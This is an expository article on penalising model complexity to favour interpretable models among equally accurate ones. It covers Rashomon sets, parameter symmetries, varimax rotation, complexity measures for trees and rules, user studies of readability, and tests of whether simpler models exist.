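# Penalising model complexity to make models easier to interpret, when many models fit equally well

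## Why equally accurate models can differ in readability

A machine learning model is a rule that turns inputs into an output, such as the facts on a loan application into an estimate of whether the applicant will repay. Training adjusts the rule to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the known answers in a set of examples. Often many different models reach almost the same loss on the same examples, but a person can read some of them in full, while others are too large or too tangled for anyone to follow. One way to favour the readable models during training is to add to the loss a second number that grows with the model's complexity.

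Most of the work on this idea concerns decision trees and neural networks. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The layers between the inputs and the output are called hidden layers. A tree with four leaves fits on an index card. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise spoken letters. It has 617 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units each, which makes about 230,000 weights.

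A larger model does not always predict better. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) reports results on a credit-scoring data set from the company FICO. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a random case of one outcome above a random case of the other. Logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the inputs, scored 0.801. A neural network scored 0.792, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, scored 0.757.

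### The penalised objective and the Rashomon set

Training under a complexity penalty looks for the model f that minimises

loss(f) + λ × complexity(f).

The penalty weight λ sets how much loss of accuracy is acceptable for each unit reduction in complexity. For a decision tree, the loss can be the share of wrong predictions and the complexity can be the number of leaves. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, so an extra leaf was worthwhile only if it corrected more than 1% of predictions. For networks, the two classic penalties are L1, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and L2, the sum of their squares.

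The formula limits how much accuracy is lost by choosing a simpler model. The selected model's penalised total is no higher than that of the most accurate model, so its training error is higher by at most λ times the reduction in complexity. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, a selected tree with five fewer leaves than the most accurate one can have at most five percentage points more training error. This assumes that training finds the true minimum, which is possible for small trees but generally not for networks.

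How much the penalty has to choose from depends on the Rashomon set: all models in a given class whose loss is within a small tolerance, ε, of the best. In symbols, if L\* is the lowest loss in the class, the set holds every f with

loss(f) ≤ L\* + ε.

If the best tree errs on 20% of cases and ε is 0.01, every tree that errs on 21% or fewer belongs to the Rashomon set. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set relative to the whole model class. The analyst chooses ε, because the data don't determine what counts as equally good. Some researchers, including McTavish and colleagues, apply the tolerance to the penalised objective instead of to the loss alone. With their settings, a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and an ε of 0.02, a tree that matches the best one's error can have two extra leaves and still qualify.

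The name comes from Breiman (2001), who took it from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses tell conflicting stories about one crime. Breiman's simplest case is a regression that may use only five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and typically many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman printed three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them, so a reader would draw quite different conclusions about which variables matter depending on the equation. With decision trees, removing a random 2 or 3% of the data could produce a very different tree with almost the same test error. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

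Breiman argues in the same article that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and supports this by comparing single trees with forests. On a letter-recognition data set, the single tree misclassified 12.4% of test cases and the forest 3.4%. On a diabetes data set, however, the error rates were 25.3% and 24.2%, too close to show much of a conflict. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, returns to Breiman's argument and argues that people who hope to recover the process behind the data could not determine which of the many good models generated it. Parikh adds, more hopefully, that a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one, though how often it does is an empirical question.

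### Three kinds of equivalence

"Equally good" can mean that two models are the same function written differently, that they are different functions that agree on the data, or only that they make the same number of mistakes.

The rule "predict yes if A and B are both true" can be written as two different decision trees. One tests A first and then, if A is true, tests B. The other tests B first. McTavish and colleagues use this pair to show how much the written form can matter even when the function is the same. If A is unknown and B is false, the first tree cannot get past its first test, while the second immediately predicts no. By a standard measure of variable importance, one variable is twice as important as the other in the first tree, and the order is reversed in the second. Such duplicates are common. On COMPAS, a data set about re-arrest within two years of release from prison, a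 search for all near-optimal trees up to three tests deep found 12,785 trees on average, which represented only 2,135 distinct functions.

Neural networks have the same redundancy. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged for any input. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) proves this. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If the units use ReLU, a common function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged.

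Models can also compute different functions that agree on the data. If every house in a set of sales records has either both a garage and a garden or neither, a model that adds £20,000 for a garage and a model that adds £20,000 for a garden will agree on every record, but they will disagree on a house with a garage and no garden. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) discusses this kind of problem as underspecification, where models meet the same accuracy standard but process the information in the data in substantially different ways. Measuring accuracy on examples held back from training does not help if those examples share the coincidence, but anyone who can read the model will notice that it prices houses by their gardens.

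Equal accuracy is the loosest sense in which models can be equivalent. Two models that each get nine cases out of ten right, but miss different ones, agree on only eight. Apicella and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement in pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in sources of randomness, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, average accuracy was around 86%, and the networks in a pool typically stayed within about half a percentage point of it. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two networks in the Rashomon set gave different answers. They call this share ambiguity, and it is a severe measure because an image counts even if only one network differs from the rest. On the easier Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, ambiguity mostly stayed below 20%. A smaller Rashomon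 set can also have more disagreement. On the tabular data sets, pools that differed in their starting weights tended to have fewer members within the tolerance than pools that differed in the order of the examples, but those members disagreed more.

Breiman's own remedy was to average many good models, which makes the predictions more stable and often more accurate. This does little to help a reader understand the model, since an average of a hundred models is much longer than any one of them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, also point out that there may be many equally good averages, so someone must still choose which one to interpret.

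### A rotation that leaves every output unchanged

The same function can be written with different weights. For example, a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁, then multiplies the result by a matrix W₂, so its output is W₂W₁x. If W₁ is replaced by GW₁ and W₂ by W₂G⁻¹, where G is any invertible 2×2 matrix, the output becomes W₂G⁻¹GW₁x. G⁻¹ and G cancel, so the output is the same for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) give this as their first example of a network symmetry in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, and it holds for hidden layers of any width.

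Suppose both matrices start as the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each hidden unit then copies the corresponding input, and each output copies the corresponding hidden unit, so the network is easy to read. Now suppose G is a rotation by 45 degrees. All eight weights then have size 0.71. The first hidden unit computes 0.71 times the first input minus 0.71 times the second, and the other computes 0.71 times their sum. The network still only copies its inputs, but to recover the first output a reader has to add the two hidden units, each times 0.71, and notice that the second input cancels.

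| Change to the network | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | Sum of squared weights (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| None: two identity matrices | 4 | 4 |
| Hidden units swapped | 4 | 4 |
| Rotation by 10° | 4.63 | 4 |
| Rotation by 45° | 5.66 | 4 |
| One unit's incoming weight doubled, outgoing weight halved | 4.5 | 6.25 |

The L2 column stays at 4 for every rotation because rotating a row or column preserves its length, and the sum of squares is the squared length. The L1 column follows the formula 4(|cos θ| + |sin θ|) for a rotation by θ, which is smallest when each unit lines up with one input and largest halfway between these alignments. An L1 penalty is therefore lowest for the readable version. An L2 penalty rules out lopsided stretching, as the last row shows, but leaves a full circle of solutions with the same penalty, and in nearly all of them the units mix the inputs.

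*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) describes the general case for deep linear networks, in which inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between layers leaves the plain loss unchanged, and the sum of squares is also unchanged if the matrix is orthogonal (a rotation or a reflection). *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) also contrasts the sum of squares with an L1 penalty, which stays the same when the units are reordered but generally changes under a rotation. In the two-unit network, one can also show that no inserted matrix brings the L1 sum below 4, and that only swaps and sign flips reach 4.

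Nonlinear functions between layers remove most of the freedom to change a network's weights without changing its output. With ReLU, Zhao and colleagues list reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors as the changes that remain. With the S-shaped function tanh, they list reordering and sign flips. But modern networks still multiply some weight matrices directly. The standard attention mechanism in language models, which scores how relevant one word is to another, multiplies two such matrices, and inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the product unchanged.

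### Simple structure

Psychologists encountered the rotation problem in the 1930s. Factor analysis explains people's scores on many tests by a few unobserved factors, such as verbal and mathematical ability. Its loadings are the weights that link each test to each factor, and rotating them leaves the fit to the data exactly the same. Louis Thurstone, who developed the method for several factors at once, proposed choosing the rotation with the most zero loadings, so that each test depends on few factors. He called the result simple structure. Under the rules he published in 1947, reprinted in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020), every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, for example, and only a few tests should load on both factors in any pair. Thurstone rotated by hand and judged the result from plots, looking for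 points that lay in two streaks along the axes.

Henry Kaiser's varimax (1958) turned the judgement into a formula. When the columns of the matrix are at right angles and of equal length, it amounts to choosing the rotation that maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the entries, which favours a few big entries and many tiny ones. For an identity matrix like those in the two-unit network, that sum is 2, and after a 45-degree rotation it is 1, so varimax and the L1 penalty both favour the unrotated version.

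Thurstone reported that such a plausible idea had met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". Anderson and Rubin gave grounds for the objection in 1956, when they showed that all rotations fit equally well if the factors follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. It seemed to follow that the chosen rotation is merely convenient and reveals nothing about the world. Rohe and Zeng answer that the objection depends on the factors being normal. If two independent normal factors of equal spread are plotted against each other, the points form a round cloud with no special direction. By a theorem of Maxwell's, no other distribution of independent factors has this property. If each factor is zero for most people and large for a few, the cloud has arms, which show where the axes belong. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five times in six (and has finite fourth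 moments) has tails heavy enough for varimax to work. Given independent factors and enough data, varimax then recovers the real factors, up to their order and sign.

A preference for sparse solutions, those with most entries equal to zero, can sometimes recover the true structure as well as provide a convenient description, but only if the true structure is sparse. When the points form a round cloud, the formula still returns a rotation, but that rotation is meaningless, which is why Thurstone insisted on looking at the plots.

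*Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) recounts earlier work showing that L1 can recover a perfect simple structure, in which each test loads on at most one factor, whenever one exists. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using $L^p$ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, proved that no other rotation achieves an equally low L1 value, apart from reorderings and sign flips. This guarantee no longer holds once some tests load on two factors. In their example with seven tests and two factors, minimising L1 gave a rotation with fewer zeros than the true loadings, while minimising the sum of the square roots of the absolute loadings recovered the true ones. The square-root criterion is much harder to minimise, however, and the two criteria gave similar answers in most of their simulations and real data, so Liu and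 colleagues still advise starting with L1.

### Causes of multiplicity, and which of them more data removes

Parikh classifies the reasons many good models exist as statistical, structural or procedural. An analyst can use this classification to determine whether collecting more data would settle which model to choose.

Statistical multiplicity comes from having few or noisy examples. A model's loss on a sample differs from its loss on the whole population by an amount that shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d measures how flexible the class of models is. Models whose true losses differ by less than this amount look equally good. Quadrupling the number of examples halves this margin, and with unlimited data this source of multiplicity, unlike the other two, disappears.

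Structural multiplicity comes from the problem itself. The rotated networks and rotated factors are cases of this, because a billion more examples would not separate two versions that give the same output for every input. Unobserved variables have a similar effect. In Parikh's example from causal inference, X might influence Z through Y, or Y might influence both X and Z. Both accounts can fit the same observations perfectly but predict different results from intervening on X. Choosing between them requires an experiment, a new measurement or an added assumption. A complexity penalty is one such assumption, and data that fit both accounts equally well cannot confirm it.

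In the house-price example, more sales records can show whether buyers pay for the garage or the garden only if some houses have one without the other. If the two go together in 99 sales out of 100, the exceptions will accumulate as the records grow and will eventually be enough to tell. If local building rules always require both or neither, no number of local sales will be enough.

Procedural multiplicity comes from how people train models. Random starting weights and early stopping lead different runs to different members of the Rashomon set, even when a single best model exists. Restricting the search to a class that excludes the best model has the same effect, because many of the remaining models may approximate it about equally well. Better algorithms or a broader class can reduce this multiplicity, but more training examples alone will not.

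Parikh counts penalties among the procedural causes, so adding a penalty may not settle the matter. The lasso, linear regression with an L1 penalty, picks more or less arbitrarily among strongly correlated inputs, and a small change in the data can switch its choice. In the garage and garden example, a model can put a weight of 1 on the garage, 1 on the garden, or one half on each, in units of £20,000, and make identical predictions on the records. An L1 penalty can't distinguish these three models, because the L1 sum is 1 for each. An L2 penalty selects the even split, because its squared weights sum to one half instead of 1, even though that model uses two inputs where one would do.

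## Choosing what to count as complexity

During training, a computer can't measure how readable a model is, so developers use a proxy for readability, a quantity it can calculate from the model. The choice of proxy can change which model training produces. In the house-price example, an L2 penalty and a count of the inputs are both reasonable measures of simplicity, but they favour different models.

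### The measures in use

| Measure | How to count it | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero coefficients | Terms in a weighted sum whose weight is not zero | How many products a reader has to add up |
| Leaves | End points of a decision tree | How much there is to read in the whole tree |
| Average path length | Tests between the top of a tree and the leaf, averaged over cases | The work behind a typical prediction |
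| Total rule length | Conditions in all the if-then rules together | How much there is to read in a set of rules |
| Features and interactions | Inputs that can change the output, and pairs whose effects depend on each other | Which facts to collect, and whether a reader can consider them one at a time |
| Nodes in a formula | Every operator, variable and constant, so 3x + y has five | The length of the formula |
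| Nonzero weights | Connections in a neural network whose weight is not zero | The size of the whole network |
| Edges in a circuit | Connections within the part of a network that is enough for one task | How much there is to trace for that task |
| Description length | Bits needed to write the model down in an agreed code | Everything that the code covers |

*An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) measures complexity by adding up the lengths of all the rules, so "if (A and B) or C" scores 3. It also caps the length of each rule, because a few very long rules and many short ones are hard to read for different reasons.

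Most of the measures count symbols in the model as written, so two trees that compute the same function can get different scores. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, define three measures on the function itself. A feature counts as used if changing it alone can change the output. Two features, j and k, interact unless the model equals the sum of a function that ignores j and a function that ignores k. The third measure counts the features whose effect is not monotone, so that raising the feature sometimes raises the prediction and sometimes lowers it. Schneider and colleagues warn that a model with low scores on all three can still be hard to read.

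Monotonicity has little to do with a model's size. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a semantic kind of simplicity, and gives the example of a model of used-car prices in which more kilometres driven should never raise the value. Requiring monotonicity did not reduce accuracy in the paper's case studies, where it was a sensible assumption.

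### Two trees and four measures

Suppose a bank has two decision trees for loan applications, and each gets 90 of 100 past cases right. One, the chain tree, first approves the 70 applicants with no missed payments. Of the rest, it refuses the 15 with incomes below £20,000, then approves the 10 with incomes above £40,000. Of the last five, it approves those with one missed payment and refuses those with more.

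The balanced tree first tests whether the applicant has been in the same job for more than two years. If so, it refuses people with debts above £10,000 and approves the others. If not, it approves people with savings above £5,000 and refuses the others.

| Measure | Chain tree | Balanced tree |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 5 | 4 |
| Longest path | 4 | 2 |
| Average path length | 1.5 | 2 |
| Features used | 2 | 3 |

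The balanced tree is simpler by the first two measures and the chain tree by the last two. Most applicants leave the chain tree after one test, so its average path length is only 0.70 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.5. A penalty on the number of leaves would select the balanced tree, and a penalty on average path length would select the chain tree.

The balanced tree has an odd property that none of the four numbers reflects. It approves an applicant with £12,000 of debt and £6,000 of savings after one year in a job, but refuses the same person after three years. For someone with no debts or savings, it does the reverse. The effect of job length is therefore not monotone. In the chain tree, a higher income never hurts an applicant and an extra missed payment never helps. Schneider and colleagues note that credit models often have to be monotone.

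Path length can also exaggerate how much explanation a decision needs. An applicant with two missed payments and an income of £50,000 passes through three tests in the chain tree, but the income alone determines the outcome, because the tree approves everyone earning above £40,000. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites a proof that a path can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary tests.

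Comparisons between different types of model are even less reliable. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) proves that a tree of depth d can represent any one-sentence policy with d clauses, but that a one-sentence policy with d clauses cannot represent every tree of depth d. The balanced tree, for instance, has a depth of two but contains three different tests. Even among trees, the number of leaves can fall while each split becomes more complicated. *Literati* (2026) trains trees whose splits can be more complex than a single threshold. On the Rice data set, one such tree with 20 leaves matched the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40.

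*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines three methods that add up the contributions of many short rules. Each rule is readable, but several can apply to the same case, some raising the score and others lowering it. The work of tracing one prediction therefore depends on how many rules apply at once, which typical rule length does not measure.

### Description length as a common unit

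Leaves, coefficients and formula nodes have no common unit, but it is possible to write any of these models down in bits. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, selects the model with the smallest value of

bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model.

In the loan example, suppose a sender and a receiver both have the 100 application forms, but only the sender knows who repaid. Sending the outcomes one by one takes 100 bits. The sender can instead send a tree and a list of the cases it gets wrong. If the forms contain eight features with 16 possible thresholds each, a test takes 8 bits: one to mark it as a test, three to name the feature and four to give the threshold. A leaf takes 2 bits, one to mark it as a leaf and one for the answer.

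The balanced tree, with three tests and four leaves, then takes 32 bits, and the chain tree, with four tests and five leaves, takes 42. Each tree makes ten mistakes. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten cases out of 100, so identifying the mistakes takes 44 bits, and stating their number takes another 7. The totals are 83 bits for the balanced tree and 93 for the chain tree.

This method needs no penalty weight, because mistakes and model size are both measured in bits. Splitting a leaf in two adds 10 bits. With 100 cases and ten mistakes, correcting two mistakes saves only 6.5 bits, but correcting three saves 10.1, so an extra leaf is worthwhile if it corrects at least 3% of cases. With 1,000 cases and 100 mistakes, it has to correct only four, or 0.4%. More data therefore justifies a larger tree, whereas a fixed penalty of 0.01 per leaf requires a 1% improvement however many cases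 there are.

The analyst still has to choose the code. If the forms had 1,024 features, naming one would take 10 bits instead of 3, adding 7 bits to every test. A code can also give shorter names to features that readers know well, so that familiar models count as simpler. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible program that reproduces the data, which might otherwise seem to avoid such choices.

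### Scoring a model by the easiest way to build it

A total in bits ignores the order in which a person takes the model in. People usually explain a linear model one coefficient at a time, and a tree one split at a time from the top. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, turn this into a measure. They treat an explanation as a series of models, each a small step from the one before, and add up the errors of the models along the way. A series m₁, …, m_K scores

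γ c(m₁) + γ² c(m₂) + … + γ^K c(m_K),

where c is the error of each model and γ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. The score of the finished model is the lowest score of any series that leads to it.

Their example predicts a child's age as 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, with both inputs rescaled to a common unit. The mean squared error is 0.25. If the explanation begins with height, the error after one step is 1.13. If it begins with weight, the first model predicts that heavier children are younger, and its error is 4.74, more than twice that of a model that ignores both inputs. With γ = 1, the explanation that starts with height scores 1.38 and the one that starts with weight scores 4.99, although both end with the same formula.

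A longer route can be better than either. Starting with a height coefficient of 1.70, then adding weight, then correcting height to 2.12 takes three steps, but the score falls to 1.28 because the first step is more accurate. A very large γ penalises extra steps so heavily that only their number matters, and the measure reduces to the number of nonzero coefficients in a linear model or the number of splits in a tree. A small γ favours models whose first steps are accurate on their own.

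Bertsimas and colleagues also compare two trees that distinguish two species of iris. Both have three splits and misclassify two of 50 flowers, so counting leaves can't separate them. But one tree's first split alone classifies the flowers much more accurately than the other's, so that tree scores better on the measure. Scoring a model exactly requires a search over the ways to build it, which may not scale to large problems.

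### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

These measures are all based on guesses about readers, and experiments have tested some of those guesses. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The predictions were identical in every group for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

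In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at working out what it would predict. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with those who saw none. The ability to work out a model's output quickly and correctly by hand is called simulatability.

Better simulation didn't lead to better decisions. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, although they would have priced ordinary apartments more accurately by following it. Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting one kind of mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to that price. A second experiment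 with lower prices gave the same result. The effect didn't appear in a third, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and in the fourth it disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of complexity within one type of model. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed results from 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. Participants used sets of if-then rules to choose food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so prior knowledge didn't help them. The table gives the estimated extra time participants took for each addition to the rules.

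| Addition | Medicine, seconds | Food, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One newly defined concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts had a clear effect in both settings. After correction for multiple tests, length had a statistically significant effect in only one setting, and repetition in neither. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept than when they referred to it by a name defined on a separate line. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, possibly because the instructions put accuracy first and people took longer instead. But people made more mistakes when they had to judge whether changing one input would change the answer than when they had to work out the answer itself.

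Size may hardly matter for other tasks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affected how well people could pick the more accurate model. However, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people were most accurate with at most eight concepts per explanation, while the largest group of participants said they preferred fewer than 16.

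People may also find a short model unconvincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) distinguish comprehensibility, which they measure by how few mistakes people make when applying a model, from plausibility, which is how likely people are to accept it. They collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered similar numbers of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible by its smell alone, and the long one listed four properties of its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

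People found longer rules more plausible when the rules were about mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37, where zero means no relationship) or the quality of life in cities (0.20). They showed no significant preference for traffic accidents or films. People may prefer longer rules partly because they misread "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means both groups together, so an extra condition can seem to widen a rule when it narrows it. When Fürnkranz and colleagues screened participants for this misunderstanding, the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms (0.28). The mushroom result comes from only ten pairs of rules, but it agrees with an older finding they review, in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

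More recently, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, studied a task without a predictive model. They showed 73 people pairs of equally good ways to pack items into bins and asked which was easier to understand. They measured how far each solution departed from the obvious method of putting the largest items in the largest bins first, how complicated the contents of each bin were, and how disordered the display was. On all three measures, people tended to find the less complex solution easier to understand. A difference of one standard deviation lowered the odds of choosing the more complex solution by 27%, 21% and 31% respectively.

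Together, however, the measures explained only about 8% of the variation in people's choices. Most participants were consistent when they judged linked pairs, so Pegler and colleagues doubt that the rest is just noise. The three measures seem to leave out much of what makes a solution easy to understand. The result for disorder also suggests that sorting a display can make a solution clearer without changing the solution.

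### Whether what compresses well is also readable

Every measure in this section relies to some extent on the assumption that a model with a shorter description is easier to understand. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention a joke by the cartoonist Randall Munroe that shows how this assumption can fail. The joke is a set of driving directions to turn left at every opportunity, except onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. Such directions could be much shorter than a list of turns, but few drivers could follow them.

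Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) state the assumption as a conjecture in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They call it the weak principle of explanatory optimism, a term taken from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025). It says, roughly, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system as long as the knowledge behind that behaviour is not too complex. The reasoning is that a successful model uses regularities in its task, and people often understand the task through the same regularities. Compression removes redundancy and leaves those regularities, so the compressed model should be readable.

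Their framework divides the cost of an explanation in two. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the model's parts and how they connect. Because it counts both, a developer can't make a model look simpler just by moving complexity from the connections into the parts, as a leaf count allows with elaborate splits. Interpretation complexity is the cost of relating the parts to ideas that the reader already has. A compressed version that does the same thing gives a better explanation only if

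fall in representation complexity ≥ rise in interpretation complexity.

If rewriting a network saves 300 bits but its new parts take 400 more bits to explain, the shorter version is worse for the reader. The experiment by Lage and colleagues gives a small example of this conflict. Defining a concept once and reusing its name is a standard way to shorten a text, but participants were slower with named concepts. The concepts were new to them, though, and someone who used the same model every day might learn them.

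Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always improves the explanation if the code never gives a shorter description to a model that is harder to interpret. Their proofs don't assume that the conjecture is true. They argue that if the conjecture fails for some model, a search with such a code will find no shorter version, and the developer will learn that the model's parts have no simpler interpretation.

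That warning depends on the code, and an ordinary code, like the one for the loan trees, takes no account of what readers find hard. The parts can become more obscure while the number of bits falls, without any increase in the penalty. User studies give some guidance on how to build a better code. Estimates from Lage and colleagues suggest that a penalty on rule sets should weight a new concept about five or six times as heavily as an extra line, although that ratio comes from artificial tasks and a single type of model.

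### Matching the measure to the task

A loan officer who works through one application at a time benefits from a short average path or, if the model is a sum of rules, from having few rules apply at once. For this officer, the bank should choose the chain tree. An auditor who has to check every possible decision must read all the leaves, so the balanced tree is better. But if the auditor's job is to compare the model with what lenders know about borrowers, interactions and non-monotone effects matter more than a difference of one leaf, and the chain tree is again the better choice.

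An engineer who wants to know how a neural network performs one task learns more from the number of edges in the relevant circuit than from the number of nonzero weights in the whole network. Description length is useful for comparing models of different types, such as a tree and a formula, if the analyst also reports the encoding used.

The experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give little reason to rely on a small model alone when people have to catch its mistakes. Flagging unusual cases and having people make their own estimate first may help more. If experts must accept the model, a developer can keep the short rule for prediction and list supporting facts beside it. Fürnkranz and colleagues review earlier work in which listing such facts made rules more plausible to medical experts. If several candidate models score similarly on a proxy, the developer can time readers on each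 and choose the one they use fastest without extra mistakes.

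## Checking whether a simpler model of equal accuracy exists

Finding the best small model can take far longer than fitting a large one. For example, finding the most accurate tree of a given size is generally NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large problem. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) therefore asked whether an analyst could tell beforehand that an accurate small model probably exists. Their answer depends on how common accurate models are in a larger class.

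### Why many good models make a simple one likely

The Rashomon ratio is the share of a model class that lies in the Rashomon set. If a class contains a million trees and 200 of them are within the tolerance, the ratio is 0.02%. For models with continuous weights, the ratio compares volumes instead of counts.

If simple models are scattered at random through the large class, and a share r of that class is in the Rashomon set, the chance that none of k simple models is in the set is about (1 − r)^k. For this chance to fall to 0.5%, r must be 0.0053% with 100,000 simple models, or 0.53% with 1,000.

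If at least one simple model is in the Rashomon set, the lowest training error in the simple class is very likely to be no more than

lowest true error in the large class + tolerance + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where the true error is the error on the whole population, n is the number of examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Suppose the best large model errs on 20% of the population, the tolerance is one percentage point, there are 10,000 examples and δ is 0.5%. The best simple model then errs on at most 22.6% of the training examples.

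Real simple models are not random draws from a larger class, so Semenova, Rudin and Parr also prove a theorem that replaces the random draw with two conditions. The loss must be smooth, so that models that are close together as functions have similar losses, and every good model in the larger class must have a simple model within some fixed distance. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of good models that can be picked from the larger class with any two more than twice that distance apart.

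For example, let the distance between two models be the share of cases on which they disagree. Their error rates can differ by at most this distance. Suppose the best forest errs on 20% of cases, the tolerance is five points, and every good forest has a small tree that disagrees with it on at most 1% of cases. Any forest with an error of 24% or less then has a small tree with an error of at most 25%, which is within the tolerance. If four such forests all disagree with one another on more than 2% of cases, their small trees must all be different, because two forests that each disagree with the same tree on at most 1% of cases can disagree with each other on at most 2%.

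The argument depends mainly on the covering condition, which can be hard to meet. Semenova, Rudin and Parr list known results on how well simple functions approximate complex ones. In one, the error bound for a function made of N flat pieces, such as a tree with N leaves, shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. Halving the bound takes four times as many leaves with two inputs, but 1,024 times as many with ten. A class of trees that covers the large class closely may therefore contain trees that are too big to read.

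### The test on 38 data sets

Semenova, Rudin and Parr ran five learning methods on 38 public classification data sets to see whether large Rashomon ratios occur in practice. The methods were logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, boosted trees (many small trees, each added to correct the earlier ones) and support vector machines (which find a boundary far from the nearest cases on either side). They estimated the ratio among trees seven tests deep, with a tolerance of five percentage points.

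The ratios look very small because a full tree of this depth has 128 leaves, which can be labelled yes or no in 2^128 ways, and nearly all of those labellings predict poorly. To find the good ones, the researchers sampled 250,000 trees with random tests for each split of the data and labelled the leaves from the training examples. They corrected for this labelling by multiplying the share of sampled trees within the tolerance by 2^−128, so dividing the published ratios by 2^−128 recovers that share.

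| Data set | Published ratio | Sampled trees within the tolerance | Accuracy of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷% | 100% | Similar |
| Voting | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁷% | 75% | Similar |
| HTRU_2 | 1.7 × 10⁻³⁷% | 59% | Similar |
| Mammographic Masses | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁷% | 47% | Similar |
| Banknote | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴¹% | 0.03% | Similar |
| MNIST 4-9 | Below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴²% | None found | Similar |
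| Monks-2 | Below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴²% | None found | Different |
| Eye State | Below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴²% | None found | Different |

Whenever the ratio was large, the five methods had accuracies within about five points of each other and did about as well on new cases as on the training examples. But all the methods also did well on Banknote and on MNIST 4-9, a set of handwritten fours and nines, where good trees were extremely rare, so good results across methods don't show that the ratio is large.

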